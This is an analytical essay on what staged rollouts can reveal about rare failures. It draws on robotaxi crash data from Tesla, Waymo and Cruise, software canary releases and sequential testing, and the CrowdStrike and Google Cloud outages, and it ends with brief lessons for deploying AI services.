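Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Six months later, its head of AI said that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Federal crash reports contain three driverless crashes a month from May to July, by Motorhead's count. Both can be true if none of the crashes before the claim was "notable", a word with no fixed meaning in crash statistics. Even if the claim is accurate, 380,000 miles without a notable incident rule out only rates above one per 127,000 miles. If "notable" means about the same as "major",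 that upper limit is still five times the collision rate Tesla gives for the average driver.

The fleet then grew very quickly. By the end of September it had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver, roughly eight times the total a quarter earlier, and 苏 reports that the total was still rising by at least 10% a week. Driverless crashes also rose, with nine in August and six in September, bringing the total to 24. One of them put someone in hospital. The crash rate per mile probably fell, and the number of crashes rose because there were many more cars on the road, though the number matters more than the rate to people in Austin. Motorhead presents the increase as crashes outpacing miles, but the newsletter's own figures put nine of the 24 crashes before the end of July and 15 in the next two months. For the rate to have risen, the fleet would have to have driven more than 750,000 miles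 by the end of July, about double the total Tesla had announced on July 22.

Over the whole period, the driverless cars had about one reported crash per 83,000 miles, compared with one per 57,000 for the earlier service, in which most cars carried monitors. With 14 crashes in one group and 24 in the other, the difference could be due to chance. The software, the streets and the fleet had also all changed by 2026. For both reasons, the lower crash rate doesn't establish that removing the monitors made the cars safer.

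A "driverless" car is sometimes driven by a remote operator. That was the case in five robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 22, according to Motorhead's reading of the reports. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator stepped in. Tesla nevertheless listed its automated system as engaged in all five. When the software gets stuck and the operator then makes a mistake, both failures appear in a simple tally as one crash by a self-driving car. The tally leaves out cases where the software gets stuck and the operator moves the car safely.

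Tesla has since added a new vehicle to the service, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. This again makes the earlier miles less informative. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026, and the same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that it meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without knowing how many miles they drove, we can't tell whether that is a poor record or an ordinary one.

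Ten billion supervised miles are enough to measure how often Teslas crash when a driver is supervising FSD, but not how many crashes the drivers prevented. The two million driverless robotaxi miles remove most of that uncertainty, but they are too few to measure serious collisions with any precision. They also come from a modified system in a limited area, so a bad result there would not prove that supervised FSD is unsafe in Ohio, and a good result would not prove that FSD could drive alone in Ohio.

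More driverless miles would narrow the gap. The robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that it matches the average driver, who has one every 660,000 miles by Tesla's figures. It reached that distance around the end of September, but the public tally does not show which crashes would count as major. To show that it matches supervised FSD, for which Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the fleet would need 16 million miles without one. If its total mileage keeps growing by 10% a week, it will reach that distance about five months after the end of September, and Tesla will probably have changed the software several times by then.

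## Waymo and Cruise: driverless taxis expanding into new cities and roads

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers city by city, which Tesla's robotaxis have not yet driven far enough to allow. The comparison strongly favours Waymo. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 the company recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, for driving into closed freeway lanes (twice) and for moving off when police had signalled them to stop.

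### City by city, then onto freeways

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo started small in each city. Its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Waymo expanded to Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company prepares for a new place with trials on closed courses, followed by phased testing on public roads.

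Waymo also expanded onto freeways. For years its passengers rode only on surface streets, until the company opened freeways to them in November 2025. A year later it offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's total mileage grew from 56.7 million in January 2025 to 170.7 million that December. The fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, and a few months later Waymo put the figure at more than 4 million.

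### What the crash comparisons can settle

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the first study with enough driverless miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious crashes, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They compared Waymo's crash rate over the 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports operators must file with NHTSA, and calculated the human rate from police records and state mileage figures.

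The human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the 11 crash types, though there may have been too few cases of the rarest types to detect a difference.

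Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026 on its safety data page. Over the 271.3 million miles, injury crashes and airbag crashes were each 82% below the human benchmark, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% below it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human benchmark | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes |
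|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 | 0 |

Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had nearly 60, a gap too large for chance to explain. Even if its true rate would normally produce nine, that rate would be about 85% below the human benchmark. The evidence is much weaker for individual new cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but human drivers would have had ten over the same distance in Los Angeles and only two in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta.

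The overall average is also a poor measure of safety in new cities. Atlanta contributes only 3% of the miles, so its injury rate could double and the overall figure would barely change. The average is more useful for established cities. The reductions have hardly changed since the December 2025 update, when they were 82%, 83% and 92%, although the mileage has grown by more than half, which is good evidence that the service did not get worse as it grew in those cities.

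Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. A rough calculation suggests it may be close. Teoh and colleagues' figures include 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Having none would make Waymo's rate significantly lower, but having three would not. Waymo's serious category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, so the result depends on how many of those were fatal. The category also omits any crash for which Waymo could not obtain the police report. A result for surface streets would not show whether Waymo is safer on freeways, where it says it has too few miles for any comparison.

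### How much depends on the benchmark

Teoh and colleagues tested Waymo's advantage over human drivers without using the company's benchmark. They read the operators' accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo and did not adjust for crashes that human drivers fail to report.

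The advantage varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but this was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly 90% below the human rate to almost four times it. Estimates for newly opened cities are normally this uncertain.

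Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area without adjustment. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below theirs. Their benchmark is probably too low for a taxi that works mostly in the crowded centre, but a reader who sees only "90% fewer" can't tell how much of that comes from Waymo's adjustments.

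Empty cars affect the injury figures too, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody aboard to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 14% of crashes when the driverless car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity to empty cars. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Having fewer people in cars also benefits the public, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

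### The school buses

A car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody would not appear in any of these figures. In release notes dated September 16, 2025, Waymo (2025) listed no reported crashes in Atlanta and left the city out of the comparison with human drivers because its cars had driven too little there. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A video of the car going around the bus made the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

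From the start, NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's fleet had driven over 100 million miles and was adding 2 million a week, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. If someone happens to film one failure in a fleet of that size, there are probably others that nobody filmed.

The Austin school district sent NHTSA 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing its school buses while the stop arm was out, all recorded by cameras on the buses. In one, a Waymo car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo had told the district in a November 5 letter that software updates had fixed the problem, but five of the 19 cases happened after that letter. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses.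 According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined and said it believed that an update completed on November 17 had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars for the fault on December 10, after they had already received the update. Two more incidents in Austin, on January 12 and 14, 2026, brought the city's total to at least 21. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reconstructed the January 12 incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

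At about 7:55 that morning, an empty Waymo car was approaching a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff advise the car while it continues to drive itself, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and there was no crash.

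In this case the software had been cautious and a person overruled it. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and an outside auditor has found that the programme follows industry best practice. But an update that makes cars stop and request help more often also makes them depend more on the agents' answers. If agents get one answer in 1,000 wrong, 10,000 questions about school buses would lead to ten violations however well the cars drive, and a test of the driving software alone would miss them.

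The five human drivers lend some support to Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people around school buses. But the drivers made separate mistakes, and correcting one would not correct the others. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a mistake can recur wherever a bus stops in a similar way, and a successful repair should end it everywhere. Repeated violations after an update therefore suggest that the repair did not fully work.

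### Why the good average did not reveal the failure

Waymo argues on its data page that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle the difficult situations that human drivers meet. This holds only for situations that regularly end in crashes. When a car illegally passes a school bus, there is usually nobody in its path, and children and other drivers can prevent a collision when there is. None of the Austin cases added to the crash count.

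If a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin had injured a child, the crash would have been hard to see in the city's average. Waymo's rates imply about 11 injury crashes there up to June 2026, compared with 68 at the human benchmark rate. One more would have reduced Waymo's advantage from 84% to 82%. The same data page lists 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians for Waymo. Cars with that record can still be dangerous around school buses, because the average covers every street and hour, while the danger to a child at a bus stop lasts for less than a minute.

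Waymo's cars record their surroundings in detail, but the recordings reveal a fault only if someone searches them for the right thing. A car that misreads a bus and drives on doesn't log an error, because it hasn't detected one. The buses' cameras were more likely to reveal the fault because the district had installed them to catch every vehicle that passes, whoever is driving. The same problem may have gone unnoticed in cities without such cameras.

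In this case, a single video led investigators to a problem that over 100 million miles of crash data had not shown. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, has said that people should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. His advice is sound for estimating how often the cars crash but poor for finding faults.

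### Closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, the first spring after Waymo opened freeways to passengers, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall report described more than a dozen incidents. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway trips later in the year.

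*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

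On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesman said the incursions had continued after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents, and that cars had entered zones where people were working. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in every other market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. It adds that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes. That figure comes from surface streets, so it is not evidence about the cars' safety on freeways.

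Two more recalls became public on November 30, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns the closed lanes, and its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but then started moving again.

Road workers are unusually exposed bystanders because they stand on a surface built for fast traffic and rely on drivers to respect cones and signs. None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or injury, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision in as many as one incursion in four.

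### New faults or incomplete repairs?

The work-zone failures look like both. The first incidents were a new fault on a new type of road. Unlike construction on surface streets, freeway work zones can have closed ramps and miles of coned-off lanes where traffic usually moves at 65 miles per hour. The autumn incidents came after a recall for much the same behaviour, which suggests the repair was incomplete. It may have worked for some closures and not others, since the June recall concerned ramp closures and construction zones and the November one concerns closed lanes more broadly. Either way, Waymo returned to the freeways before it had solved the problem.

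The school-bus fault is harder to classify. Waymo's service was new to Austin and Atlanta in 2025, so the cars may have encountered bus stops unlike those in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The fault may equally have existed for years in cities where nobody was looking for it. The November 2025 update did not eliminate the fault, and it is unclear whether it helped at all.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's update was an adequate repair. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That could be true even if the update helped, because the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. Suppose the incidents run from the start of the school year in August 2025 until March 2026, and that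 the fleet drove 2 million miles a week before the update and 4 million afterwards. About 70% of the miles would then fall after the update, and so would 70% of the incidents if it had changed nothing. If the true share is 51%, the rate of incidents per mile more than halved, while a share of 90% would mean that it rose. In its public filing, NHTSA says only "a majority" and withholds the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't tell which share is closer to the truth.

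Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging and may mean that a later update worked. But police can cite only the violations they learn of, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

Better evidence than miles driven would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met each week and how many they passed. Even without those counts, Waymo could have tested an update quickly in Austin, where the district had recorded 19 cases in roughly 15 school weeks. If the update had made no difference, the chance of no cases in the next two and a half school weeks would have been only about 5%. Waymo could have waited that long before assuring the district that the problem was solved. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about 24 school weeks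 without a case.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. That August, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet there.

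On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by getting out of traffic.

Cruise met the regulators the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging, even though they knew of it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and within days the company stopped all driverless operation. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. General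 Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Waymo also expanded quickly, so speed cannot be the main difference between it and Cruise. Waymo received the same approval on the same day as Cruise, and its driverless mileage in San Francisco grew almost 200-fold between 2022 and 2024.

Cruise's cars also seem to have driven worse than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise put its driverless total that autumn at about 5 million miles, or roughly eight such crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also found a higher rate for Cruise, using about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from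 Cruise. Both comparisons are crude because the two companies drove on different streets and at different hours, but a fivefold difference suggests that Cruise had a weaker case for expanding, even slowly.

The dragging was a design failure that more road testing was unlikely to reveal. Cruise estimated that without the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. The chance of such a collision in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. Expanding at half the speed would only have postponed it. Engineers could have found the fault earlier, without any driving, by asking what the car should do if a person was underneath it.

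Cruise's lack of candour was probably the main reason one crash led to a shutdown. The DMV could not judge whether the remaining cars were safe without a reliable account of the crash from the company, and for three weeks those cars kept driving with the same response to a collision. Waymo's record on candour also has a flaw, since it gave the Austin district a premature assurance. But it publishes its mileage and the list of crashes behind its figures, and it had filed a recall for the freeway problem before California intervened. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo only from freeways and let its service on city streets continue.

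The speed of expansion matters more once a fault exists. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate, a failure as rare as the one Cruise described would occur once every two and a half weeks to six months.

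## Canary releases in software, and the outages they missed or could have contained

Companies that run large online services change their software far more often than Tesla or Waymo, and they can usually withdraw a bad change within minutes or hours. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's automated system for judging canary releases evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Canaries are good at catching common faults, but they usually miss rare ones and those that need a trigger the canary never encounters. They also can't help when a company skips them, as the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with a file that caused a worldwide outage.

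### How engineers run a canary

Engineers first choose which users or machines will get the change and which will serve as the control group. Ideally, the two groups differ in nothing else. Google warns against comparing the whole service before and after a release, because a Monday release would then compare weekend traffic with weekday traffic. It also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

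Engineers next decide what to measure. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with problems that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a weaker choice because it can rise without affecting anyone. Extra measures add false alarms. If each of 12 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one. Engineers who see this often may start to ignore the canary.

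A canary's duration has to fit the pace of releases. A team that releases daily cannot run each canary for a week. But the canary also has to handle enough varied traffic to represent the whole service, and one that runs only at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

Google's system then compares the canary with the control to determine whether the canary is meaningfully worse, which requires at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, such as whether the new version crashes significantly more often, and fails the release if any check fails. The data for the two groups must be kept separate. If an update breaks 20% of the requests in a 5% canary, a graph of the whole service shows an error rate of only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. A graph split by version shows the canary's 20% error rate.

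If the canary passes, the engineers extend the release, often in stages. In *You'll like it*, apenwarr, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, tentatively suggests one stage for each tenfold increase in customers, because each larger stage reveals less common problems. If the canary fails, the engineers roll back to the previous version and then investigate. Davidovič and Beyer warn that Google's system learns from past releases what is normal, so if a team keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the system eventually stops flagging it.

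Comparing a canary with its control can also miss harm that reaches both. The two often share databases, so a canary that damages shared data makes the control worse too. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against absolute standards.

Some faults also cause far fewer failures in a canary than its share of traffic would suggest. Google's *Testing for Reliability* explains that most faults cause failures in proportion to traffic, but some need one request to damage data that a later request reads. These failures can grow with the square of the traffic. At 1% of traffic, such a fault might cause one ten-thousandth of the failures it would cause after full release. The same text describes a canary as "structured user acceptance" rather than a true test, because it exposes new code to whatever traffic arrives instead of checking a specific condition.

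### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

Engineers who check a release every few minutes with an ordinary statistical test, hoping to stop a bad one as early as possible, increase the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if engineers use it once, at a time fixed in advance. The measured gap between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance, so each extra check is another opportunity for the gap to seem significant.

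Developers at Netflix had been rerunning ordinary tests in this way. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. One standard test raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 comparisons, and another in 57.

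They solve this with a sequential test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone checks the results. Suppose the test measures how long videos take to start. For each version, it estimates what share of videos start within one second, within two seconds and so on, and draws a band of uncertainty around that curve. These bands are wider than ordinary ones because they must be reliable throughout the canary, not just at one moment. They narrow as data arrive, and the test rejects the new version as soon as its band separates from the old version's in the direction of slower starts.

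For n observations and a false-alarm risk α, the band extends this far on either side of the estimate:

- for a single look, √( ln(2/α) / 2n )
- for continuous looks, 0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n )

With 10,000 observations and a 5% risk, that is 1.4 percentage points for a single look and 2.8 for continuous looks. Halving a band's width takes about four times as much data, so a test that allows looks at any time is considerably slower to detect small differences, but it raised no false alarms in the 100 simulations.

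Large differences still show up quickly. In one Netflix canary, a change to the app increased the median delay before playback by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug on multiple devices stopped titles from playing. A measure of delay would have missed those failures, because a title that never starts has no delay to record. Netflix also counted successful starts, and the test detected the shortfall in about 11 seconds. Its older method, which waited for a fixed amount of data, would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

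Some companies can check their data at intervals instead of continuously. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* describes the company's use of a group sequential test, which divides the permitted false-alarm risk among successive checks and suits data that arrive in batches, such as once a day.

Tests also need a rule for stopping when a release is good, because a test that ends only when it finds a problem could run forever. Lindon and colleagues stop once they are confident that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. If that tolerance is one percentage point, a release with a fault that affects one request in 200 can pass. Sequential tests detect common faults sooner, but passing one is only weak evidence that a release has no rare faults.

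### What a 1% canary can find in an hour

A service that handles a million requests an hour might send 1% of them, or 10,000 requests, to a canary for one hour. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would occur 0.1 times on average during the canary, so the chance of it appearing at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The other 90.5% of the time, the canary misses the fault, the release goes ahead, and the fault then occurs about ten times an hour.

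| Canary | Requests handled | Average number of failures | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 5 minutes | 833 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1% for 1 hour | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5% for 1 hour | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% for 1 hour | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% for 24 hours | 240,000 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 30% for 1 hour, or 1% for 30 hours | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

A larger canary and a longer wait improve the chance of finding the fault equally well, but the larger canary causes more failures before engineers can roll back. If they need an hour after the first failure to recognise it and roll back, a 30% canary will produce three more failures on average in that time, and a 1% canary only 0.1. A 30-hour canary also covers both busy and quiet periods. But a team releasing every day cannot wait that long, so frequent releases push engineers towards canaries that are either too short to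 find rare faults or large enough to hurt more users.

These figures also assume that engineers recognise the fault from a single case, which is realistic for a crash in code that has never crashed before. If the failures look like ordinary errors, the canary needs far more traffic. Suppose the old version already fails once in 10,000 requests, and the fault raises the rate from 10 to 11 per 100,000. The canary must then handle about 6.5 million requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a single look at the data and a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes 27 days at 1% of traffic and about three days at 10%.

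Gradual expansion can also make a missed fault harder to trace. A sudden jump in errors points to whatever changed at that moment, while a slow climb over several days could have many causes. For this reason, Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) argues that a very gradual rollout can increase the total damage if nobody detects the fault until the rollout is complete.

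### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of Falcon update. The company released new code in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out content files that tell the code which suspicious behaviour to look for. Speed mattered for these files because attackers keep changing their methods, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

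On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed the Windows machines it reached. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of those running Windows (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024). Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported ten days after the release that about 99% of its Windows sensors, the installed copies of Falcon, were online again.

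The underlying fault had been in the code since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new type of content with 21 fields, for which the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the four pieces of content of this type that it released between March 5 and April 24. The July file required a specific match in the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the code tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's validation program had approved the file because it checked it as if the code would supply 21 values.

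CrowdStrike lists the success of the earlier releases among its reasons for sending out the new file. If two million machines had carried the earlier content from March 5 to July 19, they would have accumulated about 270 million machine-days without the crash. The rule of three would then put the crash rate below one per 90 million machine-days. But that bound would not apply to the new file, because none of the earlier content included a specific match in the 21st field, the condition that triggered the crash.

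A very small canary would have caught the fault, because a machine crashed the next time the code had to apply the new content. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 0.1% of the affected machines and taken the same 78 minutes to withdraw it, 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike would also have had to monitor the canary machines separately, since a crashed machine may not be able to report anything. The company says the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so the loss of an entire 1% canary might not have stood out in the total, though it would have been obvious in a separate count of the canary machines.

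Delaying security content makes customers wait longer for protection against new attacks. In this case a delay would have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, and even a short canary would have revealed the crash. CrowdStrike now sends new content through a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each step, and lets customers decide when and where to install it. It has also changed the code to check that a value exists before reading it, which prevents this crash regardless of how the company releases its content.

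### Google Cloud's untested code path

Google released the code behind its June 12, 2025 outage in stages, but the staged release did not expose the problem. Ventrata, a Google customer that had problems with its own web orders and payments during the outage, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, a component that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within the customer's quota. On May 29, Google added more quota checks and released the new code region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields entered the system, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control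 began crashing repeatedly in every region.

Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code came with an off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google did not post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

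A larger or longer canary of the new code would not have helped, because without the policy change the code did not fail, whether it handled 1% of the traffic or all of it. By June 12 the code had already reached every region.

Google says it would have caught the fault if it had put the new checks behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on gradually, starting with the company's internal projects. This is plausible only if a policy with blank fields had turned up while the feature was still limited to those projects. Google also plans to spread policy data in steps, with time to detect problems. This is a more direct remedy, because the blank fields would then have crashed one region before they reached the others.

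In both outages, the company had staged its code but not its data, and new data triggered a fault already in the code. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by staging the content file. Google could have done the same with the policy change, but no amount of staging the code would have revealed the fault beforehand. Netflix had a similar problem when corrupted catalogue data broke streaming, and its code canaries caught nothing because no code had changed. According to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), Netflix now tests new catalogue data on live traffic before publishing it widely, and can detect corruption in under ten minutes.

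Deliberate tests could have found both faults before release. Google needed one policy with blank fields, and CrowdStrike needed one test with a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike has since added such a test for every field, along with fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program many unusual or malformed inputs.

### What carries over to AI systems

Much of an AI service is ordinary software, and it can fail and recover as other software does. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use. Certain requests then disrupted the filter, and customers received error messages. According to Google Cloud, automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, they rolled back the change, and full service returned in just under two hours. If the change had instead led the filter to approve requests it should have blocked,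 customers would have received normal-looking answers, and the error rate would have stayed the same.

The lesson about staging data also applies to AI. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without touching the model, by editing its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Each of these changes needs its own canary, even if the model has already passed one. The triggers of faults are harder to anticipate than they were for CrowdStrike, which could write a test for every field in its content. Nobody can test every conversation, and a fault that depends on an unusual request or a very long exchange may not appear in millions of ordinary conversations.

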